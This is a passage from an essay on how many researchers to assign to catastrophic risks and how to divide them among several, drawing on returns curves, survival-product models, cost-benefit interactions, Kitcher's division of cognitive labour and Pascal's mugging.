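Most catastrophic risks involve many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt extended the model to a field in which each problem has its own difficulty and benefit. He assumed that the difficulties range fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

A field might have ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take ten, and ten that take a hundred, all equally valuable. The first group takes 10 person-years in total, the second 100 and the third 1,000. Each group provides the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the work, so a field that solves its easiest problems first gets roughly logarithmic returns.

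Researchers who know the benefits of each problem as well as its difficulty would start with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt finds a roughly logarithmic curve for them over the middle of the range. If they know neither and work on everything at once, returns can diminish more slowly. In one of his examples, 100 equally valuable problems are each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, the gain from another unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would halve it. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the difference matters much in practice. It arises because the field runs out of problems, and researchers usually find new ones as a real field grows.

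*Part 4* of the same series (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research, and experience curves, which relate the cost of making a product to how much of it has already been made. Such data can show that returns diminish, but identifying the right curve from them is harder. *Return on investment slipping in biomedical research, study says* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that the number of scientists had grown more than ninefold since 1965, while the number of new drugs approved in the United States had little more than doubled. A logarithmic curve could produce those figures, but so could a cube-root curve, on which going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers gains nearly five times as much as going from 10 to 20.

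Much of the theory's conclusion is also built into its assumptions. A forum post, *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, considers the claim that some lines of inquiry are many orders of magnitude more promising than others because researchers do the easiest work first, and objects that this largely assumes the conclusion. Similarly, returns in Cotton-Barratt's field are logarithmic because he spread the difficulties evenly over powers of ten. The logarithmic curve is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows little about a problem, but a specialist who knows more should be ready to drop it.

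### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists often compare problems by multiplying three factors, and the product follows from the returns curve. Let L be the expected loss from a risk and F(n) the fraction of it that n researchers remove. The next researcher prevents a loss of about L × F′(n), where F′(n) is the slope of the curve. Multiplying and dividing by n gives

L × [n × F′(n)] × (1/n)

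L is the importance of the problem, the middle term is its tractability, and 1/n is its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived a similar formula from his own model in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. It resembles the three-factor model used by GiveWell and the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and gives their "tractability" a mathematical meaning.

The product holds for any smooth curve, because n cancels out. On a logarithmic curve, though, the middle term is also constant. If each doubling of the workforce removes a fraction t of the risk, tractability equals t/ln 2, or about 1.44t, and the next researcher's value is

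1.44 × L × t / n

Only n changes as the field grows, so the value of the next person falls as 1/n.

In the earlier example, a 1% risk has an expected toll of 10 million deaths over ten years. If each doubling of the workforce removes 1% of the original risk, the next researcher prevents about 1,440 expected deaths when 100 people already work on it, and 144 when 1,000 do. If each new researcher could instead prevent 40 deaths by working on hospital safety, the field should stop growing at about 3,600 people, who would have removed only about 12% of the risk.

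Setting the formula equal to W, the value of the next best work, gives the right number of researchers: n = 1.44 × L × t / W. This number is proportional to the probability of the event, so if the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, the field should have about 360 people.

### How far tractability can vary

The right number is also proportional to tractability, t, which few people would claim to know for an unprecedented danger. Thomas Kwa has argued that tractability varies less than one might think. He supposes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and people rarely find an important problem like that still unsolved. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thinks humanity would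 do better than that on most solvable problems. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range, from about a 1% to a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

This is a useful check on casual comparisons. Someone who accepts that one problem is 300 times larger than another, but suggests that it might also be 100 times less tractable, is making a strong claim. However, the lower limit comes from a judgement about what a thousandfold increase could achieve. Kwa's argument also assumes that returns stay roughly logarithmic throughout that increase, and it excludes problems that nobody has any idea how to approach.

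A hundredfold range is still very wide for planning a workforce. In the example above, raising t from 1% to 5% increases the right number of researchers from 3,600 to 18,000, although both values of t are well inside Kwa's range.

### Flatter curves

Returns may diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns do. On an isoelastic curve, the value of the next unit of work falls as n^(−η), and logarithmic returns are the case η = 1. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that returns take this form if the amount one could spend at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law, with a few excellent opportunities and many poor ones. It reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's grants in 2021 but later described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking.

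With η = 0.375, making the field ten times larger reduces the value of the next unit of work by 58%, compared with 90% on a logarithmic curve. When returns diminish this slowly, the right number of researchers is also far more sensitive to the probability of the catastrophe, so errors in estimating that probability matter more. A tenfold fall in the probability would cut the justified workforce about 460-fold, compared with tenfold on a logarithmic curve.

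In a reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt said he still found his own assumption more natural for important breakthroughs. He thought a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises can always find more mediocre projects to pay for.

### Problems that do not fit

A logarithmic curve fits poorly when a task has a minimum scale, as vaccinating the world against Covid-19 did. When the disease appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. On a logarithmic curve, going from $1 million to $2 million should have helped as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. But neither $1 million nor $2 million could have paid to develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people, whereas the larger increase could have made a large difference. Cotton-Barratt gives the general case of a problem that includes a predictable, repetitive part requiring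 1,000 units of work, and so cannot be solved with less.

When research reduces a risk only after a minimum number of people work on it, judging one researcher at a time can fail, because the first few add nothing and hiring would stop before the work became useful. A government has to compare the whole programme with no programme, and then either pay for enough researchers to reach that minimum or fund none.

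For other tasks, progress is close to linear in the number of workers. Each person fitting air filters in hospitals adds about the same amount whether 50 or 500 others are already at work. Neglectedness matters little for a job like this until it is nearly finished. Training more fitters may be a better use of money than looking for a problem that fewer people work on.

Some problems may have no solution. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem in the first example is impossible. This halves the initial estimates, and later failures lower them further. After 1,000 researchers have worked for a decade without success, the chance that a solution exists falls from 50% to 20%, because a soluble problem would have a 25% chance of remaining unsolved after that much work. The next researcher's chance of success is then about 0.009%, a fifth of what it would be if a solution were certain to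 exist.

Early researchers may be worth more than the curve suggests if they bring in others. They can show that a danger is real, find a way to work on it and train their successors, but they deserve credit only for later work that would not have happened without them. Governments, for example, would have spent billions on Covid-19 vaccines whatever the first laboratory did with its first million dollars. A planner who credits a field's founders with their recruits' achievements cannot count those achievements again when valuing the recruits.

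### Duplication and crowding

Ten researchers do not always do ten times as much useful work as one. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which Dasgupta and Maskin, in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, attribute to the open problems and many of the possible strategies being public knowledge. If two teams use unrelated methods and each has a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If they run the same experiment, the second team mostly checks the first team's result.

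Economists who follow Jones's earlier work on growth call this kind of loss "stepping on toes". They often write the growth rate of technology as

g = c × n^λ × A^(−β)

where n is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers get in one another's way. If β is above 0, progress becomes harder as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how AI might speed up technological change, uses λ = 3/4, so that twice as many researchers make progress 68% faster. It also considers a version in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of n.

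This kind of crowding lowers Cotton-Barratt's curve without changing its shape. If n researchers do only as much useful work as n^λ people whose work never overlaps, each doubling of staff brings λ times the gain it would bring without overlap. With λ = 3/4, a doubling in the first example adds 5.6 percentage points instead of 7.5, and the value of the next person is still proportional to 1/n.

A larger field also gives its members more to read. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, modelled researchers who either catch up with the leaders of their field or, if they are already at the front, discover something new. When everyone knows who is ahead, a field of N researchers advances at a speed of about √(2N/π), so it must quadruple in size to double its speed. About 8% of researchers' work is new in a field of 100, compared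 with 0.8% in a field of 10,000. If researchers instead choose at random whom to learn from, and divide their time between learning and discovery in a fixed proportion, the speed has an upper limit, however many researchers join. The model includes only one line of knowledge, and a field that splits into specialities might avoid much of the slowdown.

The historical evidence on research productivity is discouraging. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity was declining in more than 85% of the firms sampled, at an average of about 10% a year, which would halve it every seven years. They also found that productivity had declined in medical research on cancer and heart disease. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has risen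 modestly since then, partly because companies have turned to rarer diseases, where each new drug has fewer potential patients.

These figures could mean that the easy discoveries are gone, or that the fields have become crowded. If the easy discoveries are gone, the drug industry's record would be too pessimistic a guide for a young field, which still has most of its easy discoveries ahead of it. If crowding is the cause, a young field will slow down as soon as it becomes large. Nunn and colleagues cite work by Chu and Evans that at least partly supports the crowding explanation, because it found slower progress per person in larger fields even when the fields were equally mature.

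### Work that must be done in sequence

Some steps cannot start until others finish, however many people are available. Suppose a programme would take one person ten years, and two of those years go to steps that must be done in order, such as designing a trial after seeing the results of the last one. If the other eight years of work can be split evenly, two people finish in six years, four in four years and eight in three. No number of people could finish in under two years, so hiring more would not finish the work in time if the catastrophe came in eighteen months.

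Toby Ord, whose estimates of existential risk Shulman and Thornley used, has argued that work on problems of this kind is worth more if it is done early, because a larger workforce cannot make up the lost years later. He also saw a reason to delay other work, because researchers closer in time to a danger usually know better what will help. A small group could therefore start on the steps that take longest, and most of the hiring could wait until the danger is clearer.

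### Recent measurements

In 2025 and 2026 economists published new estimates of how much researchers add, but none for reducing a catastrophic risk. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked research-active professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administration. The economists inferred from the answers how productive the professors believed they were. By this measure, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th within broad fields, and about 29 times as productive within narrower fields.

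Bertolotti and colleagues treat these ratios, which come from beliefs and hypothetical choices, as upper bounds. A much smaller difference would still matter for hiring. On a logarithmic curve, someone ten times as productive as an ordinary researcher adds as much to a field of 1,000 as an ordinary researcher adds to a field of 100, so a crowded field may still be the right place for an exceptional person.

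They also estimate that dividing the existing funding and time differently among the same professors could raise scientific output by about 160%. Under the present division, increasing the budget by roughly 40% would have the same effect. Diminishing returns would not suggest such a large gain from a 40% increase, and they attribute it to a composition effect and to changes in researchers' behaviour. If they are even partly right, a funder should look at who gets its money before concluding that a field has too few people.

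Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the return to research on AI algorithms by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same capability needs a third of the computing. They assume that research effort also triples each year, which gives a return of about 1, meaning that efficiency has doubled whenever effort has doubled. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would put the return at about 2.

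Research effort here includes computing power as well as staff, and the two have grown together, so the figure doesn't show what more people alone would have achieved. Cunningham and colleagues note that an attempt to measure how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. Also, the estimate is for research that makes AI more capable. Repeating the calculation for a catastrophic risk would require a yearly record of how far the risk had fallen, but for an event that has never happened, there are only changing opinions about how likely it is.

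AI makes the number of researchers a less reliable measure of how much research gets done. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers say AI makes them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic report that estimates roughly a fourfold gain. On a logarithmic curve, a tool that makes everyone in a field four times as productive helps as much as doubling the staff twice. It doesn't change the value of the next recruit, because the recruit's output and the field's existing output both grow fourfold. If AI systems do a growing share of the research without human help, the field's output grows but the recruit's does not, so each new person adds less.

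## Dividing a limited number of researchers among several risks

Many of the people who could work on one catastrophic risk could, with some retraining, work on another, so a funder with a fixed number of researchers has to compare the risks. If the last researcher added to pandemics prevents 300 expected deaths and the last one added to asteroids prevents 100, moving one person from asteroids to pandemics prevents about 200 more. Each move makes the next one less useful, because an additional pandemic researcher prevents fewer deaths than the one before and the loss of another asteroid researcher leaves more deaths unprevented. Moving people stops helping once the last researcher on each risk prevents the same expected harm. A risk should get no researchers if even the first would prevent less than that.

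In symbols, let Hᵢ be the harm from risk i, and Rᵢ(nᵢ) the amount by which nᵢ researchers lower its probability. When returns diminish on every risk, the best division satisfies

Hᵢ × Rᵢ′(nᵢ) = μ for every risk that has researchers

Hᵢ × Rᵢ′(0) ≤ μ for every risk that has none

Here μ is the value of adding one more researcher to the pool. If the pool can grow, hiring should continue until μ falls to W, the value of the next best work.

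### A thousand researchers and three risks

Suppose a funder has 1,000 researchers to divide among three possible events, each of which would kill a billion people. The events' mitigable probabilities over the next decade are 5%, 0.5% and 0.01%.

If returns are exponential, as in Jones's model, with a scale of 200 people, then n researchers reduce a risk whose mitigable probability is p by p × (1 − e^(−n/200)), so the first 200 remove 63% of it. Each additional researcher removes about 1/200 of the remaining risk, so the funder should put everyone on the 5% risk until it has fallen to 0.5%, which takes about 460 people. The other 540 should be split evenly between the two larger risks, which puts 730 people on the 5% risk, 270 on the 0.5% risk and nobody on the 0.01% risk.

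Both larger risks end up at about 0.13%, still 13 times the smallest risk of 0.01%. The last researcher assigned to either of them prevents about 6,500 expected deaths, whereas the first researcher on the smallest risk would prevent about 500. The pool would have to grow to roughly 2,025 people before it was worth assigning anyone to the smallest risk.

If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of staff removes the same fraction of every risk, the value of adding a researcher to a risk is proportional to p/n, where p is the risk's probability and n is the number of researchers already working on it. The funder should therefore assign researchers in proportion to the probabilities, which gives 907, 91 and 2.

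The smallest risk gets its two researchers because a logarithmic curve becomes infinitely steep as it approaches zero. But Cotton-Barratt's argument for such a curve doesn't cover amounts of work too small to solve anything, so it doesn't justify using the curve for the first one or two researchers. If we replace ln n with ln(1 + n/10), the curve has almost the same shape for hundreds of researchers, but the value of the first researcher is limited and the smallest risk gets nobody.

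The smallest risk can also receive some researchers under an exponential curve if a few people could do most of the useful work. For example, if ten people, rather than 200, could remove 63% of the 0.01% risk, four researchers should work on it.

| Returns curve | 5% risk | 0.5% risk | 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, scale of 200 people for each risk | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Exponential, scale of 10 people for the 0.01% risk only | 728 | 268 | 4 |
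| Logarithmic, ln n | 907 | 91 | 2 |
| Logarithmic with a limited start, ln(1 + n/10) | 917 | 83 | 0 |

Whether the least likely risk gets anyone therefore depends on the shape of the curve near zero, just as Jones's choice of an exponential curve allowed his best budget to be zero. A funder can learn something about this part of the curve by asking what the first five people would do. A probability of 0.01% may be enough to justify assigning them if they would build a warning system that nobody else is building, but probably not if they would mostly write papers about how unlikely the event is.

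Greater harm could also make up for the low probability. On the exponential curve with a common scale, the 0.01% event would need to be more than 13 times as bad as the others to justify assigning it a researcher. Here that means more than 13 billion deaths, which exceeds the world's population, so only someone who gives weight to future generations could consider the event that bad.

Errors in the probabilities of the larger risks have a fairly small effect on the best split. If the 5% risk is actually 2.5%, the funder should move about 70 of the 1,000 researchers away from it on the exponential curve and about 77 on the logarithmic one. Choosing the wrong curve also has a fairly small effect. If returns are exponential and the funder uses the logarithmic split, the researchers prevent 51.3 million expected deaths instead of 52.4 million. An even split, with 333 researchers on each risk,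 would prevent only 44.7 million.

The choice of curve matters much more when allocating new recruits. If the funder hires another 1,000 people, 500 should go to each of the two larger risks under the exponential curve, although one was initially ten times as probable as the other. Under the logarithmic curve, 907 should again go to the 5% risk. A funder should therefore be careful about dividing new staff in the same proportions as the old.

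Naval planners solved the exponential version of this problem when searching for submarines. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes their model, which Bernard Koopman wrote up for the United States Navy in 1946. A ship can sail a limited distance, and its target is somewhere in one of several regions. If the ship searches a region at random, its chance of finding a target there follows an exponential curve, and a larger region takes proportionally more sailing to cover. Koopman found that the ship shouldn't search a region at all if the probability per unit of area is below a threshold, so a small bay with a 1% chance of holding the target can deserve a search before a large sea with a 10% chance. Similarly, a risk that ten people could mostly deal with can deserve researchers before a more probable risk that would take many more people.

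Koopman also showed that if the search fails and the navy sends more ships, the best totals for each region are the same as if the navy had planned for the larger fleet from the start. The exponential curve fit some civilian searches poorly, such as prospecting for minerals, and *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended the method to other curves.

### Surviving every risk

The calculation so far adds the three harms together. This is reasonable for disasters that leave many survivors, because a second one would still be terrible, but less reasonable for extinction, which can happen only once. Humanity survives only if it escapes every existential risk, so if the risks are independent, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

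Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how to divide a budget T when this product is what matters. In their model, risk i has a baseline survival probability sᵢ, and each unit of money raises it by a fixed amount aᵢ, which they call the risk's addressability. A planner who spends vᵢ on each risk wants to make

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

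as large as possible. They assume that even the whole budget could not eliminate any one risk.

The answer depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which they call complacency. One more unit of money on risk i raises overall survival by S/(sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ), so the planner should begin with the risk whose ratio is lowest. Spending on it raises the sum in the brackets until it equals the ratio of the next risk, and from then on the two should share the money equally. If k risks receive anything, each gets

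vᵢ = T/k + (the average ratio of those k risks − sᵢ/aᵢ)

Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one danger and a 45% chance of surviving another, and a $100 million budget would add 30 percentage points to either chance if spent entirely on that danger. Dividing each chance by the 30-point gain gives ratios of 1 and 1.5. The best plan spends $75 million on the first danger and $25 million on the second, which raises the chance of surviving both from 13.5% to 27.6%. An even split would raise it to 27%.

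A low chance of survival can matter more than a large difference in addressability. Elga and colleagues consider two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is the product, 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings this to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%. The five-point gain raises overall survival more because it more than doubles one of the chances being multiplied, while the 40-point gain only doubles the other.

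Few people think that humanity's chances are anywhere near this bad, and for small risks the effect almost disappears. If two risks are r₁ and r₂, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂

With risks of 5% and 0.5%, the last term is 0.025 percentage points, while the risks sum to 5.5 points. Elga accepted this when a reader raised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and noted that Toby Ord had made the same point in *The Precipice*. He calculated that a small improvement to a risk we have a 90% chance of surviving helps only 10% more than the same improvement to one we have a 99% chance of surviving. If the 90% is changed to 80%, the advantage is about 24%.

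In the example of 1,000 researchers, maximizing the product of the survival probabilities gives the same division on the exponential curve, provided that researchers could in principle eliminate each risk entirely. The division of 730, 270 and 0 leaves the two larger risks equal, so neither has a lower survival probability that would justify moving researchers to it from the other.

The reader who wrote to Elga also concluded that if all the risks are small and money reduces each of them at a constant rate, the planner should spend everything on the one where a dollar removes the most risk. For small risks, then, the case for dividing researchers depends mainly on diminishing returns. A planner who believes returns hardly diminish should concentrate people on very few risks.

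### How people divided $100 million

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people divide money in line with their theorem. They asked Americans on the survey platform Prolific to act as the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. Each participant received six problems from a set of 120. Each problem gave the probability of every disaster and how much that probability would fall if the whole budget were spent on that disaster. Their results cover the 2,072 people who finished and passed an attention check: 783 in the main experiment, and 797 and 492 in two later versions.

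Participants spread the money too evenly, as measured by entropy, which is zero if all the money goes to one risk and 1.10 if each risk gets a third. The best answers averaged 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03, close to an even split.

Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce more easily, but they paid too little attention to baseline survival. When the researchers fitted a simple rule to participants' answers, the weight on addressability was about 80% of the weight that best described the correct answers, while the weight on baseline survival was only about a quarter of its corresponding weight.

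Clearer presentation in two later versions hardly changed the average answers. One version described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also told people the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of survival, which is nearly the ratio they needed. Of the people who saw this factor, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

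An online sample of the public can show that the correct answer is not intuitive, even to people given all the numbers, but not how a government department or a foundation would divide a real budget. Officials have advisers, more time and a reason to care about the answer. Elga and colleagues say that others should repeat the work with policymakers. The problems also used survival probabilities anywhere from 1% to 99%, whereas most experts expect high survival rates, at which ignoring baseline survival would be a minor mistake.

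The even spending is more relevant to actual decisions, but the experiment made it look worse than it often is. Returns in the experiment were constant, which its designers call unrealistic. Where returns diminish, someone who spreads money widely out of habit will sometimes be right. Still, in the example of the three risks, where returns diminished steeply, an even split averted 7.7 million fewer expected deaths than the best split.

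Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with an estimate of the total risk that would remain, instead of asking them to compare one project with another. The same method should work for allocating researchers. A minister may find it hard to say how many researchers should work on asteroids, but could choose between a plan that leaves a total risk of 0.27% and one that leaves 0.38%.

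### When programmes are large enough to affect one another

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when programmes are large, a ministry can go wrong by assessing each risk separately and funding every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. Paying for one programme leaves people poorer, so giving up the same amount again for another harms them more.

Suppose that two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and that each would halve people's consumption then. In this example, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and at the later date, to avert either one while the other still threatened. Averting either one costs 35%, so each programme is worth its cost when considered separately. But people would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%. Once they have agreed to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of what they would have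 left, which is less than the 35% it costs. They do best by averting one and accepting the other.

The general rule is to choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) …]

where B is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the cost, both measured by their effect on people's welfare. Benefits add up while costs multiply.

This can make starting with the best single programme a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a large catastrophe with B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones with B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 each. If only one can be averted, the large one is the best choice, with a score of 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, the highest score of any combination.

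They also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Which of these society should avert depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If it shrinks at a moderate rate, society should avert all of them except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. If it shrinks faster, society should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They describe several of the inputs as speculative, so the changing list is better evidence that the risks depend on one another than that any of them should be neglected.

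The same reasoning applies to programmes that make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, and to programmes that reduce two dangers at once. Work against nuclear terrorism, for example, might also hinder bioterrorism.

For most research programmes the effect is too small to matter. At $500,000 each, 1,000 researchers cost $500 million a year, or less than 0.002% of American GDP. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary test works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. The effect would matter for a budget as large as Jones's 15.8% of GDP, because a second programme of that size would be much harder to afford than the first.

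A country can run out of skilled people long before it runs out of money. If it has 1,000 experienced virologists, and a vaccine programme and a surveillance programme each need 600 of them, both can pass a cost-benefit test at current salaries even though the country can't staff both. A planner has to consider the two programmes together, even if they are small relative to the economy.

The value of removing one danger also depends on what other dangers exist. In the example of the two catastrophes, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, but 40% if they also faced the other, because the other would leave them poorer and make each remaining dollar more valuable. When the dangers threaten extinction, the others instead make it less valuable to remove one, as in Thorstad's correction of the biosecurity estimate. Funders who disagree about whether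 a pandemic would leave survivors may therefore disagree about whether a high risk from AI makes work on pandemics more or less valuable.

### When scientists choose for themselves

In most countries, researchers choose their own subjects within the limits of the available jobs and grants, and no planner assigns them to risks. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked whether scientists who choose freely will spread themselves sensibly among rival approaches.

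He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that one is more promising. If each chemist simply picks the method that is more likely to work, all of them pick the same one, and the community has nothing to fall back on if it fails. With exponential returns, and assuming for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, he calculated that the number of people on the more promising method should be

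n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where N is the number of chemists, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly a method responds to more people. With 1,000 chemists, chances of 5% and 0.5%, and k = 1/200, the formula gives 730. It is the same problem as dividing researchers between the two larger risks.

Kitcher found that ambition can sometimes divide researchers between methods when pure devotion to the truth can't. Suppose success brings a prize, and everyone who used the winning method is equally likely to get it. As a method becomes crowded, each person's chance of the prize falls, and some people move to the less promising method. If a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join it, the chemists end up divided in proportion to the two methods' chances of success. With a scale of ten people instead of 200, about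 909 would use the better method and 91 the other, which is enough to give the less promising method nearly its full chance.

With a scale of 200, the prize draws nobody to the 0.5% problem. Even if all 1,000 people work on the 5% problem, each has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning, while the first person to move to the 0.5% problem would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance. The community would do better with 270 people on the 0.5% problem. To get them there, a funder would have to offer a larger prize for solving it or pay people to work on it.

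The same thing can happen when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considered an S-shaped curve, on which the first few people achieve little, the next ones achieve much more, and later ones add less. A large community can then get stuck with everyone on one method, because nobody gains by switching alone. He noted that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may solve this.

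Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, criticised this model and a later one by the philosopher Michael Strevens for assuming that scientists know too much. In both, everyone knows how many people work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists who chose between two projects with equal rewards and equal maximum chances of success, one of which needed more people. Each scientist was rewarded according to how much joining a project raised its chance of success. When everyone could see what the others were doing, most worked on the project that needed more people, as they should have.

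Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how far each simulated scientist could see. At about half the original range, most scientists chose the easier project. Below about 30% of it, nobody worked on the harder one. The simulated scientists ignored colleagues they couldn't see, so they thought the easier project was less crowded than it was. Real scientists would presumably guess that unseen colleagues exist. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that such guesses are likely to be poor, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar subjects and rarely know the size of their whole field.

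They also let the scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were, while keeping the average opinion correct. This caused smaller errors. Between 1% and 12% of the 500 chose the wrong project, usually the easier one, depending on how much opinions varied and how different the projects were. In a community of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project instead. When scientists had both limited vision and varied opinions, the two errors sometimes partly cancelled out.

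Muldoon and Weisberg's deeper objection is that figures such as a 25% chance of success can only express people's opinions. A research programme that starts from false assumptions will fail however many people join it, while one that starts from true assumptions can succeed. They therefore see no reason why a whole community should agree on such figures. The objection is stronger for catastrophic risks, where researchers disagree about the danger itself as well as how to reduce it.

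In later models, scientists have less information. On his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes a landscape of possible approaches whose value scientists learn only by exploring it. Thoma (2013) remarks in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* that it has not been easy to show formally that a field needs both pioneers and people who follow up their discoveries, although such models might be expected to show this.

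All of these models concern choices within a field. Kitcher recognised that dividing people among fields is a larger problem, and that the difficulty of retraining may keep people from moving. A specialist in asteroid orbits can't simply switch to vaccine research when the prize there grows. Some of the misallocation that Muldoon and Weisberg found would be easy to reduce, since newcomers could see from a public count of who works on each risk which ones are crowded, though not how much an extra person could achieve.

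## Whether very small probabilities should count in full

In the earlier example, each event would kill a billion people, so the least likely event deserved very few of the 1,000 researchers. But if a large enough harm can make up for any probability, however small, someone can always describe an event so terrible that it outweighs every other risk. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment about a mugger.

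### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is far larger than 3^^^3, which is itself a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but Yudkowsky argued that its probability isn't small enough to offset the number of deaths. On one common view, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. Because a few symbols can describe a gigantic number, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he said he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than give the stranger the money.

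*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives this a chance of about 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is much less believable. The mugger then claims magical powers, and Pascal concedes a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. This offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over. He might have kept the wallet if he had continued to lower the probability as the promises grew.

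The same arithmetic can assign an entire research budget to one very unlikely risk. Suppose we add a fourth risk to the three in the earlier example. Its probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, but its advocates say it threatens 10³⁰ future lives. On the logarithmic curve, each risk should get researchers in proportion to its expected toll, which is 100 trillion lives for the new risk and 55 million for the other three combined. All 1,000 researchers should then work on the new risk, and the pool would have to reach about 1.8 million people before the other three together deserved one researcher. Diminishing returns don't prevent this, because the advocates can always claim that more lives are at stake.

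In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. He says that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery also develops vaccines but can't pay its electricity bill. He adds that anyone who maximises expected value must spend every waking moment on whichever action is least likely to lead to extinction. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen notes the obvious reply that the money would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. This is a good reason to refuse the pint, but it doesn't limit how much money or time the better organisation should get.

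One reader replied to Yudkowsky that paying people who make unfounded claims about large enough numbers will attract more people who make them. A funder that assigned staff according to the stakes applicants claimed would have the same problem. It could ask for evidence, but this wouldn't help with a sincere applicant whose best evidence does suggest a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of catastrophe.

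### The chance of the event and the chance of changing it

People now use the term "Pascal's mugging" more loosely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, complains that it has come to mean any argument that involves a low probability and huge stakes. In debates about catastrophic risks, it is often unclear which probability is supposed to be low.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and 1,000 more researchers would cut that to 4.9%. Together, the researchers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it, and each has, on average, a one-in-a-million chance. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, each researcher prevents 1,000 expected deaths. A 5% risk is too large to compare with Pascal's mugging, so a critic who makes that comparison has to explain why each researcher's one-in-a-million chance matters more than the group's 1 in 1,000 chance.

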